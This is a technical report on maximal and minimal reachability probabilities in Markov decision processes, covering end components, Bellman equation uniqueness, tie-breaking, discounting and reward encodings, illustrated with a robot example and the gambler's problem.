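Le Roux and Pérez (2018), in *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, studied what else the graph alone determines. They call one state *never worse* than another if its maximal probability of reaching the target is at least as high for every choice of the positive transition probabilities. For example, if the controller can choose from each of two states to reach either s or t with certainty, and every path to the target passes through s or t, then the two states always have equal values and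 a program can merge them. Deciding in general whether one state is never worse than another is coNP-complete, so probably no fast algorithm finds all such pairs. When a learner has to estimate the probabilities from experiments, merging states and deleting actions leaves it fewer to try out.

With infinitely many states, the graph alone no longer determines which states have value one. In the gambler's ruin problem, a gambler who wins each round with probability 0.6 has a positive chance of never being ruined, while one who wins with probability 0.4 is certain to be ruined, even though the same transitions are possible in both cases.

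### Avoiding a bad set, and staying safe forever

Often the controller must reach T without entering a set of bad states first. The equation then also sets V(s) = 0 on bad states outside T, while V(s) is still 1 on T and the best average elsewhere. Equivalently, Forejt and colleagues replace every action in a bad state with a loop back to the same state, which makes it a dead end. The searches and the solution methods then work as before. If the robot must reach G without entering room B, then V(B) = 0, and V(A) falls from 0.5 to 0.4 because jumping is the only option left.

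Suppose instead that the controller has a safety objective, to stay out of an unsafe set U forever. The highest probability of staying safe is W(s) = 1 − m(s), where m(s) is the minimal probability of reaching U. Putting 1 − W in place of m in the minimising equation gives W(s) = 0 on U, and elsewhere

W(s) = max over actions a of Σₜ P(s, a, t) · W(t).

Since m is the least nonnegative solution of its equation, W is the *greatest* solution of its equation among those with no entry above 1.

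Outside the terminal states, W satisfies the same equation as the probability of reaching a target, but W is the greatest solution instead of the least. The robot example shows the difference. Let F be the unsafe set, so W(F) = 0. The equation at G is W(G) = W(G), which any value from 0 to 1 satisfies, so the greatest solution has W(G) = 1. The rooms then have the same equations, and G and F the same values, as in the problem of reaching G. In every solution both rooms have the same value c, which can be anything from 0.5 to 1. The probability of reaching G is the lowest of these values, 0.5. The probability of avoiding F is the highest, 1, and the robot attains it by walking back and forth forever. The two probabilities differ because a run that never ends avoids F without reaching G.

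de Alfaro and Roy (2006), in *Magnifying-Lens Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, compute both quantities with a single loop. For reachability the values start at 0 and rise to the least solution, and for safety they start at 1 and fall to the greatest one.

### Payoffs between 0 and 1

Some processes can end in more than two ways, such as a tournament where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The equation stays the same, but each terminal state t has its own payoff w(t), and the value of a state is the highest expected payoff. In *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025) call this weighted reachability. They require payoffs of at least 0 and assign payoff 0 to a run that never reaches a terminal state. The problem can be reduced to ordinary reachability by dividing all payoffs by the largest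 one and letting each terminal state lead to a new target state with probability equal to its scaled payoff, and to a dead end otherwise.

The payoffs can change which action is best. Suppose a player can accept a draw, or play on and win with probability 0.45, draw with probability 0.2 and lose with probability 0.35. If a draw has value d, playing on has value 0.45 + 0.2d. For d = 0.5 this is 0.55, so the player should play on. If a draw is as good as a win, then d = 1 and playing on has value 0.65, so the player should accept the draw. The two choices are equally good at d = 0.5625.

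The number f, which gave a wrong answer earlier, is correct if F really has that payoff. If a robot that ends in F has still done half its job, then f = 0.5 and both rooms have value 0.75.

When payoffs can be negative, the least solution can be wrong. Suppose that ending in F has the payoff f = −3. Climbing until the run ends then has the expected payoff 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the least solution of the equation is −1 in both rooms. But the robot can get 0 by walking back and forth forever. The greatest solution doesn't give the right value either, because the equation also holds with any number above −1 as the value of both rooms.

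A state in the middle of the process can also serve as a terminal state if its value is known. For Markov chains, Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and their co-authors make one state terminal with a guessed value, solve the rest of the chain, and then apply the Bellman update once to that state. For the robot that always climbs in B, a guess of 0.6 for B gives 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.54. The update lowers the guess, so 0.6 is too high. A guess of 0.4 gives 0.46, so 0.4 is too low.

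### In the target at a fixed time

A controller may need to be in T at one particular time, for instance when a ferry leaves. Having been there earlier does not count. The recursion for k steps again starts with 1 on T and 0 elsewhere, but each round now replaces the values of the target states with averages too:

Xₖ₊₁(s) = max over actions a of Σₜ P(s, a, t) · Xₖ(t) for every state s, including those in T.

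If the process can never leave T, the probability of entering T within k steps equals the probability of being in T after exactly k steps. The two can differ when the process can leave T. For example, let T = {B}, since the robot can leave room B. Starting in A, it can enter B within k steps with probability 1 for every k ≥ 1. The highest probability of being in B after exactly k steps is also 1 if k is odd, since the robot can walk back and forth. For even k ≥ 2, walking back and forth would leave it in A, so it has to climb once and stays in B with probability 0.4. The values therefore alternate between 1 and 0.4 and have no limit as k grows, so the exact-k problem has no counterpart without a fixed number of steps.

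Forejt and colleagues treat the more general case where each state has a reward and the goal is a high expected reward at step k. Their examples include the expected length of a queue after 200 steps. A good policy usually has to take the current step into account. In one small example with k = 3, no memoryless policy can match the best plan, which is to wait two steps in the starting state and then move to the state with the highest reward, which the process must leave one step later.

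### Continuous state spaces

Engineers often need the same recursions for quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or position. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) covers systems whose state combines a discrete mode with continuous variables. Its main example has several rooms with one heater each, and at most one heater can run at a time. The mode is which heater is on, the continuous variables are the room temperatures, and random disturbances affect the temperatures at every step. The controller has to keep every room within a given temperature range until a time limit N.

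Let A be the safe set, and let Q(dt | s, u) be the distribution of the next state t after control u in state s. An integral takes the place of the sum. Written by the number of steps left, the highest probability of staying in A satisfies

- W₀(s) = 1 if s is in A, and 0 otherwise;
- Wₖ₊₁(s) = sup over controls u of ∫ Wₖ(t) Q(dt | s, u) if s is in A, and 0 otherwise.

The recursion comes from writing safety as a product. Give each time step a factor of 1 if the state is in A and 0 if it is not. The product of the factors is 1 exactly when the process is safe throughout, so its expected value is the probability of safety. The opposite event, leaving A at some time, is the maximum of the opposite factors. This leads to a second recursion, for the lowest exit probability Eₖ, which is 1 outside A and inside A satisfies

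Eₖ₊₁(s) = inf over controls u of ∫ Eₖ(t) Q(dt | s, u), with E₀(s) = 0.

Abate and colleagues prove by induction that Eₖ = 1 − Wₖ. The induction step works because the average of 1 − Wₖ is 1 minus the average of Wₖ, and the infimum of 1 minus a quantity is 1 minus its supremum.

With infinitely many controls, an optimal policy may not exist, because the supremum need not be a maximum. Abate and colleagues prove that one exists if, in every safe state and for every number λ, the controls whose integral is at least λ form a compact set. This always holds if there are finitely many controls.

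Summers and Lygeros added a target in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010). Let T be a target inside the safe set A. The highest probability of entering T within k steps, without leaving A first, satisfies

- V₀(s) = 1 on T, and 0 elsewhere;
- Vₖ₊₁(s) = 1 on T, 0 outside A, and sup over controls u of ∫ Vₖ(t) Q(dt | s, u) in the rest of A.

In a variant of the problem, the process must stay in A until the final time and be in T at that time. The starting vector is the same, but states in T no longer keep the value 1, and the integral applies in all of A. If T equals A, this variant is the safety recursion of Abate and colleagues. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues extended the approach to dynamic games, where an opponent also chooses controls, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*.

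The time limit matters more here than in the finite case. *On the Connections Between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) points out that, over an infinite time, a random system will in general leave any compact set with probability 1. If the disturbances are normally distributed, for example, one large enough to push the system out can occur at any step, and eventually one does. The probability of staying in range forever is then 0 under every policy, so it can't be used to compare thermostats.

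### Tasks in temporal logic

Many tasks depend on the order of events, such as "a warning comes before the shutdown". Engineers write such tasks in a temporal logic, a formal language about what happens next, eventually or always. Software translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the events one by one. A new MDP, the product, tracks the states of the process and the automaton together, and the task becomes a reachability problem there. In an example by Forejt and colleagues, a device detects a fault. With probability 0.8 it issues a warning and then shuts down, and with probability 0.2 it shuts down at once. The automaton enters an error state if the shutdown comes first. The maximal probability of reaching an error state in the product is 0.2, so the task succeeds with probability at least 0.8 under every policy. The automaton must be deterministic, so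 that each run of the process matches exactly one run of the product with the same probability. For tasks about infinite behaviour, such as "always eventually return to base", the target consists of the end components of the product where the controller can stay forever and satisfy the automaton's acceptance condition. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but in practice it is usually much smaller than the MDP.

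### The end of the process and the end of the recording

Reinforcement learning programs typically learn values from experience collected in episodes. An episode can end because the process reaches a terminal state or because a time limit cuts it off. After a cut-off the process could have continued, so its last state is not a failure. Pardo and colleagues made this distinction in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and argued that, when a time limit exists only for training, the learner should use its current estimate of the last state's value instead of 0.

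Counting cut-offs as failures can change what the robot learns. Suppose a clock stops an undecided episode with probability 0.2 after each step, and the learner records 0 whenever this happens. This multiplies the value of the next room by 0.8. Repeatedly climbing in B then has value 0.3 / (1 − 0.8 · 0.4), about 0.44. Walking from A has 0.8 times this value, about 0.35, which is less than the 0.4 for jumping. The learner therefore jumps from A and succeeds with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5.

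A time limit can also be part of the task. If the robot's battery lasts for ten steps, running out of power is a real failure and has the value 0. The correct values then come from the recursion with a step limit, and the state needs to include the number of remaining steps, since the best action may depend on it.

Using an estimate in place of 0 at a true dead end is also a mistake. If the program does not mark F as terminal, the robot stays there until the time limit, and the learner updates its estimate for F with that same estimate. The estimate therefore stays at its initial value f, and the values of the rooms converge to 0.5 + 0.5f. A learner that uses estimates at cut-offs still needs the dead ends to be identified.

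## End components: when the controller can wait forever

In the robot example, V(G) = 1 and V(F) = 0 are the correct terminal values, yet the Bellman equation still has infinitely many solutions. Write a and b for the values of rooms A and B. They must satisfy

a = max(b, 0.4) and b = max(a, 0.3 + 0.4b).

The robot can walk from A to B, so a ≥ b, and it can walk back, so b ≥ a. Both rooms therefore have the same value c. The equations become c = max(c, 0.4) and c = max(c, 0.3 + 0.4c), which hold exactly when c ≥ 0.4 and c ≥ 0.3 + 0.4c. The second inequality simplifies to c ≥ 0.5, which implies the first. Since c is a probability, the solutions are exactly the values of c from 0.5 to 1.

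The true value is the least of these, 0.5. A pair such as (0.8, 0.8) solves the equation only because A gets its 0.8 from B and B gets its 0.8 from A. Both ways of reaching G are worth less than 0.8, since jumping gives 0.4 and climbing gives 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.62.

Baier, Größer and Ciesinski state in the handbook chapter *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems*, as a theorem, that the maximising equation has a unique solution once targets have the value 1 and dead ends the value 0. They omit the proof as "rather technical". The robot is a counterexample. The theorem does hold for their own example, the Monty Hall game, because the contestant makes one decision and the game ends. Haddad and Monmege (2016) found the same false statement in a standard textbook, as they report in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, though Forejt and colleagues got this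 right in their tutorial. Value iteration from 0 still rises to the least solution.

### What an end component is

The false solutions come from the robot's ability to walk back and forth forever. An *end component* makes this ability precise. It is a non-empty set C of states, together with a non-empty set of chosen actions for each state in C, such that

- no chosen action can lead out of C, and
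- the process can get from any state in C to any other by chosen actions alone.

The set {A, B} is an end component with the actions "walk" and "return". It excludes climbing because a climb may end in G or F. For the same reason, B is not an end component by itself, although a climb sometimes ends in B. G and F each form an end component with the action "stay".

Inside an end component, the controller can also get from any state to any other with probability 1, as *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) notes. One way is to pick among the component's actions at random. The process then stays in a finite set of states where each state can reach every other with positive probability, so it visits them all with probability 1.

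A *strongly connected component* of a graph is a largest set of states in which a path leads from each state to every other. This is a weaker property than being an end component, because each step of a path only has to be possible, while an end component must let the controller stay inside it with certainty. Suppose the floor between the rooms is slippery, and walking from A ends in F with probability 0.1. The rooms are still strongly connected, but they are no longer an end component, because a robot that keeps walking back and forth eventually ends in F. The equation for A becomes a = max(0.9b, 0.4), and the false solutions disappear. If b were equal to a, both would be 0.4, but climbing would then give a probability of 0.46, so b could not be 0.4. Therefore b = 0.3 + 0.4b, which gives b = 0.5 and a = 0.45.

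End components also differ from the recurrent classes of a Markov chain, which are the strongly connected sets that the chain cannot leave. In an end component the controller can stay forever but can often leave, as the robot can by jumping or climbing. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) points out that maximal end components, those that are not part of a larger one, generalise both recurrent classes and strongly connected components. They are the recurrent classes if every state has only one action, and the strongly connected components that contain at least one cycle if every action has only one possible outcome.

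A controller can keep the process going forever only inside an end component. Under any policy, consider the collection of states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run. Each time the controller takes an action, each possible successor has a fixed positive probability of coming next. So if an action occurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 all its possible successors do too, and no action in the collection leads out of it. The run also keeps going from each of these states to all the others, so with probability 1 the collection is an end component.

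### Best at every step, and never at the goal

A program that has found the correct values can still produce a useless policy. At the true values, walking from A has value 0.5 and jumping has value 0.4, so walking is the only best action there. In B, returning has value 0.5 and climbing has value 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.5, so the two actions tie. A controller that walks in A and returns in B takes an action of maximal value at every step but reaches G with probability 0.

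The same failure appeared earlier in the process with infinitely many states, where moving on was always best and never led to success, but here it needs only two rooms. A false solution is worse because it can remove the tie. At (0.8, 0.8), only walking and returning attain the maximum, so a controller choosing maximizing actions has to walk back and forth.

With a finite number of steps left, climbing is strictly better than returning, but after k rounds of value iteration from 0 the difference is only 2.625 · 0.4ᵏ. After 45 rounds it is about 3 · 10⁻¹⁸, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers near 0.5. A program may then compute equal values for the two actions and choose to return.

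*Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2012) describes the same problem in games where two players move at the same time. A memoryless policy derived from the values after a round of value iteration may not achieve those values. It does if it is proper, meaning that against every opponent the play reaches the target or a dead end with probability 1.

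### Choosing actions that lead towards the target

To fix this, the controller breaks ties by distance to the target. Call an action in state s *best* if the expected value of V at the next state equals V(s). Let d(s) be the smallest number of steps in which the process can reach the target with positive probability using only best actions, or infinity if it cannot. In every state outside the target with finite d(s), the controller takes a best action that has a possible successor at distance d(s) − 1. In states of value 0, it can take any action.

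In B, climbing may reach G at once, so d(B) = 1. In A, the only best action is to walk, so d(A) = 2. Returning from B leads to a state farther from G, so the controller climbs. The distance must count only best actions. Otherwise the jump would be the shortest way from A, and the robot would succeed with probability 0.4.

The rule gives an optimal policy in every finite MDP. The proof, which has two steps, also shows that some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal, a fact this report has used from the beginning.

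First, every state with a positive value has a finite distance. Suppose not, and let Z be the nonempty set of states with V(s) > 0 and d(s) infinite. Best actions in Z lead only to Z and to states of value 0. Let x be V with all values in Z lowered by the same small percentage. For a best action in Z, the average falls by exactly that percentage, so it equals the new value. The other actions in Z had averages strictly below V(s), and if the percentage is small enough, these averages are still no higher than the new value. Outside Z, the values have not changed and the averages have not risen. So B(x) ≤ x, and fixed point induction gives V ≤ x. This is impossible, because x is smaller than V in Z.

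Second, the policy attains V. Let n be the number of states and η the smallest positive transition probability. From any undecided state of positive value, the policy enters the target within n steps with probability at least ηⁿ. The probability that the process avoids both the target and the states of value 0 for kn steps is therefore at most (1 − ηⁿ)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows. If the process stops on entering the target, every action the policy takes preserves the expected value of V, which therefore remains V(s). After many steps, nearly all of this expected value comes from runs that have entered the target, where V = 1. So the probability of reaching the target from s is V(s).

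The same idea supplies the check for lower bounds that fixed point induction lacks. Chatterjee and colleagues attach to a guessed vector x a second vector r of distances. An action counts as *increasing* if the average of x over its next states is at least x(s). The checker tests three things:

1. x ≤ B(x) in every state.
2. Outside the target, r(s) is at least 1 plus the smallest r among the possible successors of increasing actions.
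3. r(s) is finite wherever x(s) is positive outside the target.

If x and r pass, then V ≥ x. For the robot, x = 0.5 in both rooms passes with r(B) = 1 and r(A) = 2. The guess 0.8 fails because only walking and returning are increasing at that value, so r(A) would have to be at least 1 + r(B) and r(B) at least 1 + r(A), which no finite numbers satisfy. This proposal needs one extra number per state, whereas an earlier one required the program to certify its whole list of end components.

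### Finding the end components

Merging removes the false solutions themselves, so that the equation alone determines the values. A program first has to find the end components. The union of two that share a state is again an end component, so each state belongs to at most one maximal end component, and a search for the maximal ones suffices. Haddad and Monmege describe the standard method:

1. Start with one piece that contains all states and all actions.
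2. Delete from the piece every action that may lead out of it.
3. Split the piece into its strongly connected components, using only the remaining actions.
4. If the piece did not split, it is a maximal end component, unless it is a single state with no actions left. If it did split, go back to step 2 with each part.

For the robot, the first pass deletes nothing and splits the states into {A, B}, {G} and {F}. Jumping and climbing may lead out of {A, B}, so the program deletes them. Walking and returning still connect the rooms, so {A, B} is a maximal end component. On the slippery floor, the program also deletes walking. Returning alone does not connect the rooms in both directions, so {A, B} splits into {A} and {B}. Returning now leads out of {B}, so the program deletes it too, and neither room has an action left.

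Every repetition splits a piece, so there are at most as many rounds as states, and each round takes time proportional to the number of transitions. The 2011 paper on Büchi games gave a faster algorithm, which takes time quadratic in the number of vertices. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) reduced the expected time to the number of transitions, up to logarithmic factors.

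Programs store the states of very large models as compressed sets instead of lists, which calls for a different kind of speed-up. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, sped up the method above for such models. No path leads out of the set of states reachable from a given state v, so an action that may enter this set from outside cannot belong to any end component. The usual method identifies such an action only after computing all the strongly connected components, and it processes the action several times before then. If v is G, for example, the set is just {G}, and the program can delete jumping and climbing immediately. Bansal and Singh tested their algorithm on 368 benchmark models with a limit of 240 seconds each. It solved 19 more than the next best, the standard method for compressed sets, and was 3.81 times as fast on average on the 149 that both solved. In an earlier comparison,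 that standard method had outperformed algorithms with better theoretical guarantees.

### Merging a component into one state

All states of an end component have the same maximal reachability probability, because from any of them the controller can reach any other with probability 1 and then follow the best policy from there. A program can therefore replace the component with a single state. The new state keeps every action of the original states that may lead out of the component and drops the rest.

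For the robot, rooms A and B become one state with two actions. Jumping is still worth 0.4, and a climb that neither succeeds nor fails leaves the robot in the merged state. The equation is

v = max(0.4, 0.3 + 0.4v).

The value v must satisfy v = 0.3 + 0.4v, whose only solution is v = 0.5. If v were 0.4, for example, climbing would be worth 0.46, more than the supposed maximum. Removing the walking also removes the circular constraints a ≥ b and b ≥ a.

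Some end components have no action that leads out. If such a component contains no target state, all its states are dead ends, and Haddad and Monmege merge it into the failure state.

An optimal policy for the merged process also gives one for the original. The best action in the merged state is to climb, which belongs to B, so the robot climbs in B and walks towards B from A, using the end component's own action. In a larger component, the controller first heads for the state to which the chosen action belongs. Merging does not preserve the number of steps, so the method is for problems without a step limit. With two steps left, the merged state has value 0.46, but the robot in A can only get 0.4 because the walk takes up one of the steps.

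After the merging, no end component remains outside the terminal states. If one did, undoing the merging would give an end component of the original process larger than a maximal one. A merged state cannot form an end component by itself either, because each of its actions can lead to another state.

### Why only one solution remains

Suppose that no end component remains outside the terminal states, and that x and y both solve the maximising equation with the correct terminal values. If x and y differ, one is larger somewhere, say x. Let g > 0 be the largest value of x − y, and let D be the set of states where x − y = g. D contains no terminal states, because x and y agree on them.

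In each state s of D, let the controller take an action that attains the maximum for x. Then x(s) equals the average of x over the next states, while y(s) is at least the average of y. The gap g at s is therefore at most the average gap over the next states. No gap is larger than g, so every possible next state must also have gap g and belong to D. This means the controller can stay in D forever, so D must contain an end component, which contradicts the assumption.

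Phalakarn and colleagues call this argument maximality inheritance, because the successors of a state with the largest gap also have the largest gap. They use it for Markov chains and for games. The assumption fails for the original robot. For x = (0.8, 0.8) and y = (0.5, 0.5), D consists of both rooms, and the actions that keep the robot there are walking and returning. When the solution is unique, value iteration converges to it from any starting vector with entries between 0 and 1, as Varonka and Watanabe recall, so it can also approach the solution from above.

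The argument needs finitely many states, since otherwise there may be no largest gap. The gambler from earlier who wins each round with probability 0.6 has no choices and no end component outside ruin, yet the equation for the probability of ruin has infinitely many solutions, namely 1, (2/3)ⁿ, and every weighted average of the two.

### Why the minimum needs no merging

To minimize the reachability probability, the controller tries to avoid the target. If an end component contains no target state, the controller can stay in it forever, so the minimal probability is 0 in all its states. The search for zero states finds all these states and makes them terminal, so no end component is left among the undecided states.

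The uniqueness proof also works for the minimising equation, with one change. In each state s of D, we take an action that attains the minimum for y instead of the maximum for x. Then y(s) equals the average of y over the successors of s, and x(s) is at most the average of x, so all successors have the same gap between x and y as s does. The minimising equation therefore has a unique solution once the zero states are set to 0.

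For maximum reachability probabilities, finding the states with value 0 or 1 does not remove every end component, because the states in an end component may have any value. For example, {A, B} has value 0.5 and remains. The maximum probability of staying safe forever, however, is 1 minus the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state. Its equation has a unique solution once the states from which the controller can stay safe with probability 1 are assigned the value 1.

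### The gambler's problem

A standard exercise in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook shows how easily a modeller can introduce an end component by accident. A gambler has a whole number of dollars between 1 and 99 and wants to reach 100. In each round the gambler stakes a whole number of dollars, from 0 up to the smaller of the current capital and the amount still missing. The gambler wins the stake with probability 0.4 and loses it with probability 0.6. The process ends at 0 or 100.

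Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*, derived the exact solution. Bold play, which always stakes the largest permitted amount, is optimal. It gives

V(s) = 0.4 · V(2s) for s ≤ 50, and V(s) = 0.4 + 0.6 · V(2s − 100) for s ≥ 50.

V(50) = 0.4, V(25) = 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16, and V(75) = 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.64. Smaller stakes can be worse. With 50 dollars, a stake of 25 has value 0.4 · 0.64 + 0.6 · 0.16 = 0.352, which is less than V(50).

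If every stake is at least one dollar, there is no end component between 1 and 99, because every bet from the smallest capital in a set may lose and leave the set. The Bellman equation therefore has a single solution. Wang and colleagues prove this with the same argument about the largest gap, following it down from one lost bet to the next until the capital reaches 0, where the gap is zero.

Ties between positive stakes are also harmless. With 51 dollars, a stake of 49 is worth 0.4 + 0.6 · V(2), and a stake of 1 is worth 0.4 · V(52) + 0.6 · V(50) = 0.4 + 0.24 · V(4). These are equal because V(2) = 0.4 · V(4). The gambler may choose either, since the game ends with probability 1 if every stake is a positive whole number.

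However, the list of stakes in *RL value iteration*, an excerpt from the textbook, starts at 0. A stake of 0 leaves the capital unchanged, so each capital s from 1 to 99 is an end component by itself, and the maximum in its equation includes V(s) itself. One false solution has the value 1 at every capital from 1 to 99, because a stake of 0 is then worth 1 and no bet is worth more. Another is x(s) = s/100, which gives a gambler with 50 dollars a chance of 0.5 instead of 0.4. A stake of a dollars lowers the expected capital by 0.2a, so under x the best stake is always 0.

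Value iteration from 0 still finds the true values. But at those values a stake of 0 ties with bold play at every capital, so a program that breaks ties in favour of the smallest stake returns a policy that never bets. Here merging means deleting the stake of 0.

If stakes can be any positive amount, deleting the stake of 0 does not remove every false solution. Wang and colleagues show that the equation for this continuous version has exactly one false solution with values between 0 and 1, which again equals 1 at every capital strictly between 0 and the target. The gambler can stake 10 dollars, then 5, then 2.50 and so on. These stakes never total more than 20 dollars, so a gambler who starts with 50 goes on betting forever and reaches neither 0 nor 100.

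## Reachability probability as an expected reward

Much of the theory and software for Markov decision processes deals with maximizing the expected total of rewards received at each step, with no target set. A reachability probability can be written as such an expected total, because the probability of an event is the expected value of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If the process gives a reward of 1 when it first enters the target set T and 0 at every other step, the total reward of a run is 1 if the run enters T and 0 otherwise. For every policy, including those with memory, the expected total reward from a state outside T is then the probability of entering T, and the highest expected total is V.

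### Paying for success exactly once

The Bellman equation for reachability has no rewards and gives target states the terminal value 1. The reward version pays 1 for a step into T and gives target states the terminal value 0:

u(s) = max over actions a of Σₜ P(s, a, t) · (r(t) + u(t)), where r(t) is 1 if t is in T and 0 otherwise.

A step into T contributes a reward of 0 plus a value of 1 in the equation for V, and a reward of 1 plus a value of 0 in the equation for u, so the two equations agree in every state outside T. For the robot in B, climbing has the value 0.3 + 0.4 · u(B) in both. The values differ only in T, where V is 1 but u is 0, because a process that starts in T has no step left on which to earn the reward.

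A program that uses both versions at once counts every success twice. For the robot, climbing then has the value 0.6 + 0.4b, so b = 1, and the program outputs a success probability of 1 for both rooms. The mistake doubles the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the same, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

Rewarding every visit to the target is also a mistake. The robot stays in G forever, so a reward of 1 for each step there gives an infinite expected total under any policy that reaches G with positive probability, and jumping looks as good as climbing. If the process can leave the target, the totals may be finite but still misleading. Suppose one action enters T with probability 0.9 and ends the run, while another enters T with probability 0.5 and then visits it three times in total. The expected numbers of visits are 0.9 and 1.5, so maximizing the expected reward selects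 the second action, even though it is less likely to reach T. The modeller can prevent this by stopping the process at the first entry, or by adding to the state a marker that records whether the process has already entered T.

Giving a reward of 1 at every step in G does work if the controller maximises the long-run *average* reward instead of the total. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) use this encoding for games in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*. Once a run is in G, it receives 1 per step forever, and the finitely many steps before that do not affect the average, which is therefore 1 for a run that reaches G and 0 for any other. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) does the same for games where two players move simultaneously, after making every target state absorbing. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*,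 assigns a cost of 1 to every step outside the goal, so that the average cost is the probability of never reaching it.

### Four Bellman equations side by side

Reachability is one of four closely related problems. In the table, r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, c(s, a) is the cost of that action, and γ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of the next state. In the total-reward row, no reward is negative.

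| Problem | Equation outside terminal states | Terminal value | Is the operator a contraction? | Right solution | A run that never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | x(s) = maxₐ Σₜ P(s,a,t)·x(t) | 1 in T | not in general | the least non-negative one | counts as 0 |
| Total reward | x(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + Σₜ P(s,a,t)·x(t)] | 0 | not in general | the least non-negative one | keeps all it collects, perhaps infinitely much |
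| Discounted reward | x(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + γ·Σₜ P(s,a,t)·x(t)] | 0 | yes | the only one | has a finite total |
| Expected cost to a goal | x(s) = minₐ [c(s,a) + Σₜ P(s,a,t)·x(t)] | 0 at the goal | not in general | the only finite one, under conditions given below | costs infinity |

An operator is a *contraction* if applying it to any two vectors multiplies the distance between them by at most some fixed factor below 1. The distance is usually the largest absolute difference between the vectors in any state, sometimes with a weight for each state. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly to any starting vector converges to that point. There cannot be two fixed points because applying the operator would leave the distance between them unchanged.

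The discounted operator is a contraction with factor γ. If x and y differ by at most d in every state, their averages over the next state also differ by at most d, and multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γd. The rewards cancel, and taking the best action cannot increase the largest difference.

Without γ, the same argument shows only that the distance does not grow. For the robot, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8) both solve the reachability equation, so the operator leaves them 0.3 apart. The operator is a contraction, if distance is measured with suitable weights on the states, when every policy ends the process with probability 1. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991), trace this result to a lemma of Veinott's. For example, once the robot's two rooms are merged into one state, the right-hand side max(0.4, 0.3 + 0.4v) multiplies distances by at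 most 0.4. Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, use the term "contracting" for MDPs that end with probability 1 under every policy. They rely on this property to compute expected totals of rewards that may be positive or negative, for which the least solution is not always the right one.

An equation can have a single solution even if its operator is not a contraction. In an example by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, the controller can stay in the same state at cost 1 or move to the goal at cost 2. This gives the equation x = min(1 + x, 2), whose only solution is 2. The operator maps 0 and 0.5 to 1 and 1.5, which are equally far apart, so it is not a contraction. Iteration still reaches 2, but it takes two rounds from 0 and 102 rounds from −100.

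### Discounting as a chance of being stopped

Discounting multiplies a reward in step n by γⁿ⁻¹. The expected total is the same if rewards keep their full size but the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, because it then makes its nth step with probability γⁿ⁻¹. Otsubo uses this construction, multiplying every transition probability by γ and adding a jump to an artificial terminal state with probability 1 − γ. The discounted value of the entry reward is therefore the probability of entering T before a random stop.

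This solves both problems with end components. No policy can keep the process going forever, so the equation has only one solution, and waiting no longer has the same value as making progress. With γ = 0.9, for example, climbing in B has the value 0.3 / (1 − 0.36), about 0.47, while returning to A has the value 0.38.

However, the stops also change the values, and so can change which action is best. In A, jumping has the value 0.4. Walking to B and then climbing repeatedly has the value 0.3γ / (1 − 0.4γ), which is higher than 0.4 only if γ is above 0.4/0.46, about 0.87.

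| γ | Value of walking from A | Value of jumping | Best action in A | Its probability of success without stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.353 | 0.4 | jump | 0.4 |
| 0.85 | 0.386 | 0.4 | jump | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.422 | 0.4 | walk | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.492 | 0.4 | walk | 0.5 |

With γ = 0.85 the robot jumps, as it did earlier when a time limit cut the learner's episodes short. With γ = 0.9 the policy is correct, but the value of A still comes out as 0.42.

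Both errors vanish as γ approaches 1. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which uses reachability to measure the side effects of an agent's actions, includes a proof. Let N be the number of steps until the process enters the target, or infinity if it never does. The paper defines discounted reachability as the highest expected value of γᴺ over all policies. For a fixed policy, γᴺ tends to 1 on every run that reaches the target and is 0 on every other run, so its expected value tends to the probability of reaching the target. Applying this to an optimal policy shows that the limit of the discounted maximum is at least the maximum reachability probability. The discounted maximum also never exceeds that probability, because γᴺ is at most 1 on successful runs and 0 on all others. Since 1 − γᴺ is at most N · (1 − γ), the discounted value of a policy is too low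 by at most 1 − γ times the expected number of steps, counting only runs that succeed.

In a finite MDP, some discount factors below 1 already give a policy with the highest probability of success. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues cite Blackwell's 1962 theorem that a single memoryless deterministic policy is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. Letting γ tend to 1 shows that this policy also has the highest probability of success. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every discounted optimum has this property, and gives an upper bound on it for any finite MDP. For the robot, this factor is 0.4/0.46. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to language models that solve problems in many steps. Each problem has its own threshold below 1. For a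 finite collection of problems, any γ between the largest threshold and 1 preserves the best policy for all of them while still favouring shorter solutions.

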